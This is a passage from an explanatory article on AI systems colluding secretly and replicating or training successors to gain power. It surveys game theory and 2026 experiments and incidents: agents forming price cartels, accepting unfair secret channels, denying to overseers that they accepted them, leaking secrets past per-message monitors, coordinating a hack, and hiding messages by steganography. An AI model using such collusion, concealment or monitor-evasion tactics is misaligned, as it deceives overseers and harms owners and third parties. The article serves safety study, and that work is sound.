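# Secret Coordination Between AI Systems and Their Independent Creation of New AI Systems as Routes to Power

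## What secret coordination and independent creation of AI systems mean

An AI system that sought more influence than its overseers had granted could get help by secretly cooperating with existing AI systems or by creating new ones that share its aims. Researchers study both as possible steps towards loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Both routes grow out of ordinary practice, since companies run many AI systems side by side and use AI to build more AI.

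### The basic terms

Suppose an insurance company gives most of its software work to coding agents. An *agent* is an AI model running with tools and a task, able to take many steps without a person directing each one. Here, an agent reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and submits the fix. The insurer rents the model from an AI developer and has 4,000 agents working at once. These are *instances*, or running copies, of one model, and they all use the same *weights*, the numbers learned in training that define the model. Anyone who has the weights can run or modify the model, so the developer guards them and the insurer has no access to them.

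An *overseer* is the person, organisation or automated check responsible for seeing and correcting what an agent does. Examples are the insurer's engineers, who review finished code; the developer's safety staff, who watch for misuse; and an automated monitor that reads each agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

Suppose the developer now uses some of its own agents to help build the next version of the model by writing training code, sorting data and grading practice answers. The new version is a *successor*, meaning a new or modified AI system that an existing AI system builds, trains or helps to train. The old model, its copies and its successors form a *lineage*, a group of AI systems linked by descent through copying or training.

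A model is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that the developer or user did not intend, even if there is no malice involved. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that the rest will pass is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A model can also learn the wrong lesson in training without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

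### Power, and why very different aims could make it useful

For an agent at the insurer, power would consist of ordinary resources and influence. Computing capacity lets it run longer or run more instances, and money buys more capacity. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, open systems that its task doesn't require. The agent could also influence decisions, such as which code goes live or what a manager believes about a fault, and it could influence future training through the data and grades that shape the next model. Influence over training differs from the rest because it can change the goals of later systems.

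*Power-seeking* means acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what the task and the overseers allow. An agent that finds a stray password and uses it to open the payroll database is seeking power, even if its only aim is to finish its task sooner, whereas an agent that asks for a bigger server and gets one is not. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI system's access, which is the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, which are the actions it is authorised to take. In the payroll example, the password gives the agent access without permission.

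The usual explanation for why a system built to fix software would seek power is *instrumental convergence*. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applies this thesis to any agent that is "sufficiently goal-directed". According to the thesis, such an agent will tend to pursue more resources, its own continued operation and freedom from outside correction, because these help with almost any aim. For example, extra computing capacity would help an agent whether it aims to pass as many tests as possible, keep customers clicking or prove theorems, and an engineer who might switch it off or retrain it would be an obstacle to any of those aims. The argument's weak point is the condition that the agent be "sufficiently goal-directed". A system that answers each request and pursues nothing beyond it has no use for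 a server next month, and an agent whose task ends today gains little from power that takes a week to win. An attempt to gain power can also fail and lead to the correction that the agent had reason to avoid. The thesis therefore gives a reason to expect some tendency to seek power in capable, long-running agents with open-ended aims, but it does not show that any particular model has that tendency.

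### When cooperation becomes collusion

Most cooperation between agents is what their owners intended. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts its *principal*, and they expect that agents with a common goal will most often be ones that a single principal has deployed on one task. The insurer's agents, for example, divide up the bug list, share files and check one another's work. Evidence that agents talked or helped each other therefore does not by itself show that they colluded. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call the difficulty of telling useful cooperation from collusion the "boundary problem".

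Authorisation separates secret coordination and independent creation from legitimate work, but the boundary is not sharp. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes guidance that asks them to avoid actions their principals have prohibited or "would prohibit if asked", and not to collude with other AIs, or with other copies of Claude, in unsafe behaviour. The words "would prohibit if asked" cover gaps in the written rules. Nobody at the insurer wrote a rule against agents agreeing to approve each other's code unread, but everybody there would object. Permission must also come from someone entitled to give it. Under the same guidance, a thief who has stolen the weights has no authority over the model, and neither does an employee who bypasses the company's official processes. Even authorised conduct can be unsafe, and Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid gathering disproportionate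 power when a user offers it.

*Collusion* is cooperation among agents that benefits them or their aims at the expense of others or of the rules their overseers set. In *secret collusion*, the agents also hide the nature of their cooperation from overseers, for instance by *steganography*, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one so that an observer does not know it exists. In *tacit collusion*, the agents adjust to one another's actions without exchanging messages. The best-known case involves pricing software. Hammond and colleagues report that German petrol stations began adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, and that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. This strongly suggests that the algorithms had adapted to collude.

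Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs in the definition, and a small example shows where they differ. Two of the insurer's agents review each other's code and agree to approve each other's work without running the tests. They make this agreement in the shared log, where any engineer could read it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical risk analysis, would not classify this as collusion, because its definition requires secrecy as well as rule-breaking and a cost to others. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) would, because it defines collusion as coordination that departs from the designer's intended rules. It reserves the term "secret collusion" for agents that communicate through hidden channels. The paper does not require intent to deceive, since simply optimising a badly specified objective can produce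 the same behaviour. Hammond and colleagues use the broadest of the three definitions, which covers any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They doubt that one can ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm, and they point out that existing law may not forbid what such algorithms do.

A more formal approach keeps harm as a condition for collusion and drops the others. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) models the agents as players in a repeated game in which each sees only part of what is happening. One way for the whole group to play is *weakly collusive* relative to another if it gives every colluder a higher payoff and every victim a lower one. It is *strongly collusive* if both ways of playing are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

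Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) object in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that this reintroduces intent, because one must know what each agent values to say whether it gained. Their counterexample is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). No agent ended up worse off, and the victim was an outsider. The objection is fair, but an analyst could meet it by adding the outsider to the game as a player and assigning the payoffs from the developer's stated objectives.

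Rose and colleagues prefer their own two-part test. The agents must have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries, or by watching one another's past actions, and each must then have taken an action that an outside party classes as harmful. They would have liked to require that the communication caused the harm, but checking that means rerunning events without the messages, which is often impossible, so they settle for correlation. As a result, two agents that chatted about something harmless and then cheated separately could be mistaken for colluders. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) instead judge collusion by how far a group's outcome falls short of the best that full cooperation would have achieved.

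Definitions based on actions and outcomes are more practical for people who have to catch misconduct, because they don't require proof of what an agent intended. Secrecy still deserves its own term because it can delay detection. The open trade in the shared log is bad practice, but an alert engineer can stop it in a morning, whereas the same trade in hidden messages might run for months.

### Four ways to create an AI system

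Launching a sub-agent is the easiest way for an AI system to create another. For example, one of the insurer's agents might split a large job among twenty new instances. The weights stay where they are, and the helpers normally stop when the job ends. The launch is authorised if the overseers let agents delegate, the helpers stay within the task's budget and permissions, and the monitor can see them. It is unauthorised if the agent starts helpers for a purpose outside its task, lends them credentials issued only to itself, or runs them where nobody logs their actions.

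*Self-replication* means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other machines. The copy can outlast both the task and the customer's account. The developer's engineers constantly copy the model by loading its weights onto more servers to meet demand, and an agent that manages servers may do so on their instructions. The insurer's agents, by contrast, run on the developer's service, so to make an independent copy they would have to steal the weights. A firm that uses a model with openly published weights already has them, so its agents face a lower barrier. Unauthorised copies are one form of *rogue deployment*, which means instances running without their developer's authorisation or oversight, whether on the developer's own machines or elsewhere.

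An agent can also modify an existing model, either by training it further on chosen examples or by changing its weights directly. Permission to do this has to cover how the model will change. Suppose engineers approve a variant that is better at insurance software, and the agents preparing the examples pick ones that also make it lenient towards other agents' mistakes. The engineers have not approved that leniency, even though they approved the training run. The most direct case is a model modifying itself. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should not influence its own training or adjust its own values in ways that no appropriate principal has approved.

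Training a new model from scratch needs the most computing capacity, data and engineering, so it would be hard to do in secret. It is more likely that a training run everyone knows about would give the new model an aim nobody approved. *Handoff*, the step-by-step delegation of AI research, its review and its decisions to AI agents, increases this risk because systems that could skew the new model do more of the work of building it.

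An AI system can seek power by colluding with systems that already exist or by creating new ones. Colluding gives it the use of its recruits' access. An agent that wins over the instance reviewing code and the instance managing servers can use both sets of permissions without breaking into anything. But recruits may have other aims, and they may refuse or tell an engineer. A new system starts with only the permissions its maker can pass on, and it has to run on somebody's hardware, but its maker has some influence over its aims. A copy has the same weights as its maker, while a trained successor may not turn out as planned. Recruiting is also limited to the agents already running, while an agent can make as many copies as the available machines can run.

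The two routes can also combine, since an agent may collude with a copy of itself. Idowu and colleagues call the ease with which someone can fork or modify an agent "identity fluidity". Human anti-collusion rules have no real counterpart to it, since colluding firms are usually separate firms.

### How risk assessments have listed these abilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) treated the creation of AI systems as a skill and collusion as a tendency. It named nine dangerous capabilities for which developers should test. One was "AI development", the ability to build new AI systems from scratch or adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks. Another was "self-proliferation", which included breaking out of a local environment, earning money, buying cloud computing with it and operating many other AI systems. The paper listed collusion separately,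 alongside power-seeking, among the behaviours that tests of alignment should look for. This division has held up poorly, because both dangers involve skill and inclination. Hiding a message from a capable monitor takes skill, which Motwani and colleagues later measured, and an agent able to build a successor may or may not be inclined to build the one its overseers asked for.

Later lists of dangerous AI capabilities kept self-copying but mostly left out collusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists autonomous replication and power-seeking as separate entries among five dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including an AI system's ability to create or maintain "copies or variants" of itself. The list had no separate entry for collusion or for building new AI systems. They mentioned collusion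 in their chapter on reliability and wrote that empirical evidence "remains limited".

That judgement was out of date within five months. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the Hugging Face investigation, puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200. Agents in the same incident worked together for days at a time, so the view of Bengio and colleagues that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible is also out of date. Their finding that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, is dated too, because the test results they charted came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which their makers have since replaced several times.

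Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They judged autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies they had on it gave conflicting evidence. These labels grade the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. Collusion is not among the eight properties they scored, all of which describe a single system.

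## Why separate AI systems might cooperate against their overseers

An agent that colludes takes a risk, because its partner may cheat it or report it to an engineer. Even if agents have no sympathy for each other, that risk could be worth taking or could disappear if each agent gains from a deal that runs over many rounds, if several instances have the same goal, or if training has given agents a habit of helping whoever they work with.

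### Mutual gain in repeated dealings

Suppose two agents run competing drinks machines on the same street and agree to keep prices high. Each earns $10 a day. If one undercuts the other, it wins most of the customers and earns $15 that day. Once the agreement breaks down, both charge competitive prices and each earns $6 a day. Undercutting pays better on any single day, so the agreement can last only if the agents expect to keep competing and can punish each other for cheating.

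A standard model of this assumes that once an agent defects, its partner never cooperates again. An agent earns πc per round while both collude, πd in the round when it defects, and πn per round after collusion has collapsed. Relative to earnings in the present round, the agent weights earnings in the next round by δ, a number between 0 and 1, earnings two rounds away by δ², and so on.

An agent that colludes for ever earns πc + δπc + δ²πc + …, which adds up to πc/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now earns πd once and πn in every later round, which comes to πd + δπn/(1 − δ). Collusion is stable if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives πc ≥ (1 − δ)πd + δπn, and rearranging gives the condition:

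δ ≥ (πd − πc) / (πd − πn)

The numerator is the extra money an agent earns by cheating once. The denominator is the difference between what it earns on the day it cheats and what it earns on each competitive day that follows. For the drinks machines, πc = 10, πd = 15 and πn = 6, so δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56, which requires little patience. If an agent cares equally about every round and δ only reflects the chance of another round, a δ of 0.56 means an expected run of just over two rounds.

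The risk of detection makes collusion harder to sustain. Suppose that in every round there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers the collusion and ends it, after which both agents earn $6 a round. Future profits from colluding are then only 90% as likely to arrive, so the patience threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.56/0.9, or about 0.62. Now add a $10 fine for agents caught colluding, which a defector escapes. The expected fine is $1 per round, so colluding is worth $9 instead of $10, and the threshold becomes (15 − 9)/(0.9 × 9), or about 0.74. With these numbers, a fine above $31 would push the threshold past 1, and no amount of patience could sustain the collusion. This helps explain why the policy proposals include fines.

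Collusion can last when this condition holds, but it may never start, because the agents still have to find each other, agree on terms and notice cheating. If both know which round is the last, cheating in that round can't be punished, so the threat of punishment stops working in the earlier rounds too. If one of the insurer's agents fixes a single bug and then stops, it has almost no future benefit to lose by cheating. Collusion is easier to sustain when agents interact quickly. If two agents reprice drinks every minute, a cheat keeps its advantage for only a minute before the other responds, so each round matters little compared with those that follow and δ is close to 1.

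The same arithmetic applies to the insurer's two code reviewers who approve each other's work unread. A reviewer cheats if it lets its partner approve its code unread and then properly reviews the partner's code.

### Price-fixing and secret advantages in experiments

Much of the evidence comes from pricing. To collude tacitly, sellers only need to see each other's prices and respond to a price cut with one of their own. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) reviews earlier work in which learning algorithms in simulated markets learned to collude on prices without being told to. It also cites studies in which language models fixed prices, divided up markets and coordinated as sellers in auctions.

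Language models can also make such agreements in words. In the "Arena" version of Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, several AI agents run vending machines at the same location. Claude World, an unofficial site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised an agreement with all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one partner. When the others went along, Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

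Cartel formation fell in one later model and rose in another. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though these samples are small. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but that does not fully explain the difference. Even after adjusting for volume, its rate of coordinating emails was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

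These agents did not clearly work against whoever set the task. TechFeed notes that Vending-Bench judges an agent only by its final bank balance, and a cartel raises that balance at the expense of simulated customers. The results show that models will readily cooperate with rivals when it is profitable, which is one component of collusion against overseers. Another is a willingness to take an advantage that an agent knows is illegitimate.

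Zeng and Rudzicz tested this by offering agents an explicitly unfair advantage that they could refuse without penalty. Four agents played one of two games. In *Liar's Bar*, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge faces a higher risk of elimination. In *Cleanup*, players gather apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. The researchers offered an agent one of two tools, either a private channel to a partner or private strategic hints for them both, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool switched on only if the partner also agreed.

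Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging the unfairness. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer, but their refusals depended on the wording. When the same tools were offered without the language about unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Adding ethical concerns to the offer cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16%.

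The pacts benefited the agents that joined them. In *Liar's Bar*, colluders with a private channel cut their rate of challenges from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Nearly three-quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. Only small open-weight models played the full games, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a leading model would exploit a pact.

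The same study offered the tools to newer models, whose choices were less uniform. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair channel in 6% of trials and the unfair hints in 68%. Claude Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel in every trial and the unfair hints in none. Both models accepted both tools every time when the wording was neutral. Telling Opus 5 that an outside evaluator could inspect its decision reduced its acceptance of the unfair channel from 100% to 20%.

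The researchers then asked agents that had accepted a neutrally worded offer whether they had done so. When the questioner could see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol denied it in 13% of cases, and in 40% when admitting it would lose it points, while Opus 5 never denied it. Sonnet 5 usually denied accepting fair tools as well, so its denials may have had little to do with protecting a pact, though they would still have misled an overseer who relied on them.

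Models may have accepted the channel because bluffing is part of the game, or because an offer from the game's designer looked permitted. Zeng and Rudzicz checked for this by removing the designer from the offer. Eight of the ten accepting models still took the channel at least 96% of the time, but GPT-4.1 fell to 52% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B to zero. Removing the instruction to maximise points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, while all eight open-weight models behaved as before. The instruction therefore explains part of the result for some models, but most took the advantage without it.

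### Shared aims among instances of one model

Two agents that want the same thing can collude without the threat of punishment. In the drinks machine example, suppose that an agent earns $2 on a day when its partner undercuts it. If each agent cares only about its own machine, cheating is tempting because it brings in $15, compared with $10 from colluding. But if both care about the combined takings, cheating yields $17 and colluding yields $20, so neither has a reason to cheat, and the deal holds even if δ is zero and they will never meet again.

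Instances of a single misaligned model could be in this position. Suppose training has left the insurer's model with the final aim that as many tests as possible pass, wherever they run. All 4,000 instances would then share that aim. One of them could take the blame for a deleted test, or accept being shut down, if this let the others carry on. Overseers could not easily win it over by rewarding it individually, because it would value the reward only as a means to the common aim.

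Copies of a model with identical weights can still have different aims. Many aims refer to the agent that holds them, so two copies that each want their own task to score well become rivals when they need the same server. Instances also receive different instructions and read different material, and either can change what they pursue.

A hobby experiment by snats, in *The agents, they just want to talk*, illustrates the difference. snats told copies of GPT-5.6 to each live as long as possible on a limited budget of tokens, the units of text that a model writes. The copies could draw more tokens from a common pool and, though nobody told them so, take tokens from one another. They quickly worked out that they shared the same space, but still ended in a tragedy of the commons, in which users of a shared resource ruin it because each takes too much.

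In a larger case, Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems, all running on the same model. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), some agents learned to cheat and the cheating suddenly spread. Other agents then began trying to counter it, even though they ran on the same model as the cheats.

Copies with selfish aims might still cooperate because each can expect the other to decide as it does. Two instances that face the same choice with the same information will probably decide alike, so an agent deciding whether to join a pact can treat its own choice as a good guide to its copy's. If it refuses, the copy probably refuses too, and both lose the benefit. This reasoning weakens as the instances' instructions and histories diverge, and is strongest between agents with the same task. The OpenAI agents of July 2026, for example, teamed up with what investigators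 at the evaluator METR called their "exact duplicates" (quoted in Policy Tensor, *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, 2026).

Researchers can also give agents a shared aim and observe how they behave. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues had teams of agents work on hospital scheduling, software tickets and meeting times. All members of a team were supposed to raise a single team score. The researchers gave two members a private channel and, in some runs, a hidden objective. They describe such an agent as if it maximised (1 − λ)Fn + λFc, where Fn is the team's score and Fc is the hidden objective. Only the team's score counts at λ = 0, and only the hidden objective counts at λ = 1. The agents do not calculate λ, and the researchers set it only indirectly, through instructions.

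To measure collusion by actions, Nakamura and colleagues calculated each agent's *regret*, which is how much better the agent would have done by choosing its best option, with everyone else's choices unchanged. A pair has an advantage when its average regret is lower than its teammates'. A separate model read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

When the instructions told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage over runs with no private channel. The score for collusive messages also rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19. Without such instructions, 11 models gained an advantage and only 2 showed the rise in message scores. Nakamura and colleagues call this "unprompted collusion", but the count of 11 is weak evidence by itself, because about half of the models would show an advantage by chance even if a private channel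 made no difference. An extra channel may also simply help two agents coordinate, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of added communication.

The stronger finding is that most models will pursue a hidden group objective when given one, though they did not always do it well. Some pairs planned in their messages to collude but then often took ordinary actions, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2 did not take better options even when they moved first.

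An agent's position also mattered. In the hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies were the most effective. When the researchers told such pairs to sabotage the team, its shortfall rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while teams without sabotage stayed below 0.1. Colluding agents that share an aim don't have to fear betrayal, but they still need competence and access.

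### A trained habit of helping other agents

Developers have good reasons to train agents that help one another. In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and asked them to review one another's findings. An agent that withheld information or ignored other agents' questions would be of little use in such a team.

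Training that rewards teamwork rewards agents for answering requests, sharing what they know and trusting what their teammates tell them. It may not teach them to check whether a request is proper, especially if their teammates in training never made improper ones. The habit of helping could then carry over to requests for help with something forbidden, even if the agents share no aim and the helper expects no future favours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did post ways to cheat for others to use.

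The habit could equally help the overseers. Developers also train models to help the people they work for and to refuse harmful requests, and models can refuse such requests from other agents as well as from people. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the training examples, so the argument supports some risk of spillover but doesn't show how large it is.

A peer's offer can change an agent's conduct. In a November 2026 test by the AI Alignment Foundation, coding agents disclosed a secret in 2% of 43 ordinary runs and in 15% of 181 runs in which other agents made their help conditional on the disclosure. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents gave up keys to finish tasks they were stuck on. Agents also ran untrusted scripts twice as often after being warned that they would be replaced if they failed.

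The 2% is from a single run, so the size of the increase is uncertain, though chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. The motive is less clear. The help was conditional, so the exchange looks more like a trade than a kindness, and the effect of the replacement warning suggests that pressure to finish also mattered. A habit of helping would be easier to see if a peer asked for the secret and offered nothing in return. The test does reveal a weakness that the drinks-machine model leaves out. The agent gave away something that belonged to its owner, so it lost little by the deal and could be tempted even if it met the peer only once.

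### Would rival systems betray one another?

An overseer might hope to turn agents against each other by using systems from competing developers. These systems have different training and probably different aims, so one of them could gain by exposing the rest. A large conspiracy is also harder to keep secret because any member could reveal it. If each of 20 agents independently has a 5% chance of telling an engineer, the chance that none does is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

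Several experiments support this hope. In July 2026, Andon Labs ran an Arena match between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. Giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin made it the cheapest seller. It finished first with about $7,400, against about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) also focuses mainly on the deals that the models broke.

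One unwilling model can also prevent others from forming an alliance. In the secret-advantage experiment, when GPT-4.1 accepted an offer of hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down every invitation, so only 3% of the offers of hints to GPT-4.1 led to a working alliance.

However, an AI system that betrays its partner is not necessarily serving its overseer. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the price agreement and then broke it to enrich itself. Repetition also discourages betrayal, as the condition on δ shows, because an agent that expects many more deals with the same partners has a reason to keep its agreements, even if they have no other aims in common.

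Refusals offer less protection against collusion than GPT-4.1's failed alliances suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the same tools when nobody called them unfair, and a colluding system has no reason to call them that. Colluding systems can also choose more willing partners. When Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted an offer of hints, it chose GPT-4.1 as its partner 99% of the time, and almost all of Gemini's alliances went ahead.

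The calculation for 20 agents also assumes that each agent decides independently whether to talk. If all 20 are instances of one model with similar instructions, they will tend to make the same choice. In the extreme case, the chance that nobody talks is the same as for a single agent, 95% instead of 36%. Adding a second developer's model makes exposure more likely only to the extent that the two models decide differently, and ten of the twelve models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested, from several developers, made nearly the same choice.

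Agents also have not reliably reported one another when it mattered. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It suggests this may be because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Colluding groups may often form this way, so the agents most likely to object never learn of the collusion.

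Diversity therefore makes secret cooperation harder to arrange and maintain, but it does not ensure that any agent will report it. An honest agent can do so only if it discovers the plan and has somebody to tell. Import AI notes that the Google DeepMind agents that opposed the cheats lacked the tools to stop them.

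## How agents could recognise partners and hide what they say

Suppose one of the insurer's coding agents wants a reviewing agent to approve its code without reading it, while an automated monitor reads every message between them. The coding agent must first notice a possible partner, then find out whether that partner is willing and agree on a plan with it, all without alerting the monitor.

Any of these steps can fail. The agent may not know that another agent will read what it writes. The reviewer may be honest and report the offer. Two willing agents may misunderstand each other, so that one expects a favour that the other doesn't know about. The monitor may catch them during the approach, before they gain anything. If each step had an independent 70% chance of success, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent, since two copies of one model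 may find the first three easy for the same reasons. If nobody is watching, agents can also skip the last step of evading a monitor, as they did on the openly readable message boards of 2026.

### Making first contact

Agents that cannot yet talk can still meet if they independently choose the same place. Game theorists call such a choice a *Schelling point*. Two strangers who have to meet in a city might both go to the main railway station at noon. In a small experiment, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a researcher told models from five companies to match one another's answers to 75 prompts. They did better on concrete prompts, such as naming a European capital (they chose Paris), than on open-ended ones. GPT-5, the best of the five, averaged 1.84 matches per prompt with the other four.

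*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) studied whether copies of one model would share quiz answers through a wiki when the prompt forbade sharing. The prompt did not mention that the other players were copies. Each copy took a four-question quiz with notes that answered only two of the questions. The answers were random numbers, so a copy could not know them from training. All the copies could write on the wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's answer only by choosing exactly the same page title. The researchers counted it as collusion when a copy read an answer it lacked on another copy's page and used it.

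Averaged over five models, pairs of copies colluded in 17% of the cases where they could have. The rate rose to 39% with 16 copies and 56% with 128, because a copy is more likely to find an answer when more copies are posting. In a group of 16, eight copies hold each answer. If each of them independently had a 17% chance of posting it where a given copy would look, that copy would find it 77% of the time. The actual rate is lower because a copy that looks somewhere unusual finds nothing, however many others post in the usual place, and because some models seldom post at all.

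The differences between models were larger than the effect of group size. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, and across 14 models it did not rise with general ability. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule was in force. When the researchers removed the rule, the copies settled on one page and used each other's answers in 55% of cases. They could evidently find each other, so obedience to the rule had prevented collusion.

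Mixing two models reduced collusion below the weighted average of their separate rates, because copies of each tended to choose their own model's titles. This somewhat supports the hope that diverse systems would find it harder to conspire. However, Tan and colleagues told every copy about the wiki, so their game did not test whether copies could find a place to write.

A signal is also useless if the recipient isn't looking for it. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) reports that a few informal attempts to signal to a model instance that had not been told to expect hidden messages all failed. Shirnin and Kudelya did not test this systematically.

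### Finding a willing partner and agreeing on a plan

An offer to collude is risky because the listener may report it. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from an alliance and loses 9 if it is reported. If every unwilling listener reports the offer, the agent gains on average only when the chance that the listener is willing exceeds 90%. Overseers can therefore discourage offers without catching all of them, provided that honest agents are common and have an easy way to report. An agent approaching its own copy can be more confident, because its own willingness is evidence that the copy is willing too.

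In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) call this problem "collusion initiation". They found that some frontier models can signal their willingness to collude at above-chance rates, while others fail without guidance.

Two willing agents still need compatible plans. Motwani and colleagues analyse this in terms of *common knowledge*, meaning that both agents know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. A reviewer that understands a deal but doubts that its partner does may be unwilling to go first. In practice, agents can often coordinate with something weaker, such as a high probability that both have understood.

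Agreement becomes harder as a plan gets more detailed. If two agents each have to make ten choices and have an 80% chance of matching on any one of them, they will match on all ten only 11% of the time. In 2024 tests by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with a copy of itself on a simple scheme for hidden messages about 56% of the time, but on a complex one only about 16% of the time. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, conclude that the main barrier for leading agents is now settling on matching choices without prior contact, rather than technical skill. They saw no complete agreement in the hardest settings.

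Agents that meet repeatedly have more than one chance to agree. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, paired agents that had never worked together. One agent in each pair knew a secret with four possible values and was told to keep it confidential. It sent its partner ordinary work messages, which a monitor screened one at a time. The pair scored whenever the partner acted on the secret correctly, so the first agent had a reason to leak it.

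After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents passed the secret on correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the monitor approved every message in the final check. A receiver with no memory of the earlier rounds identified the secret from the same messages only 26% of the time. Like that receiver, the monitor saw each message without the history that gave it a second meaning.

With Sol still receiving, GPT-5.6 Terra was almost as successful in the sender's role, at 96%, but three other models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 22%, near chance. Claude Opus 5 averaged 37% but succeeded clearly in only three of its ten games. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4%, largely because the monitor rejected nearly all its final messages.

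### The prisoners' problem and perfect hiding

Researchers usually model hidden messages with the *prisoners' problem*, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in the 1980s. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will separate them at the first sign of a secret. Ordinary encryption would hide what their messages mean, but a page of gibberish would still give them away. They need steganography, which hides the fact that there is a secret message.

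Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden sees a letter and must decide whether Alice wrote it normally or put hidden content in it. Suppose that the letters come in three kinds, A, B and C, with these probabilities:

| Kind of letter | No hidden content | Perfect hiding | Imperfect hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 40% |
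| B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 30% |

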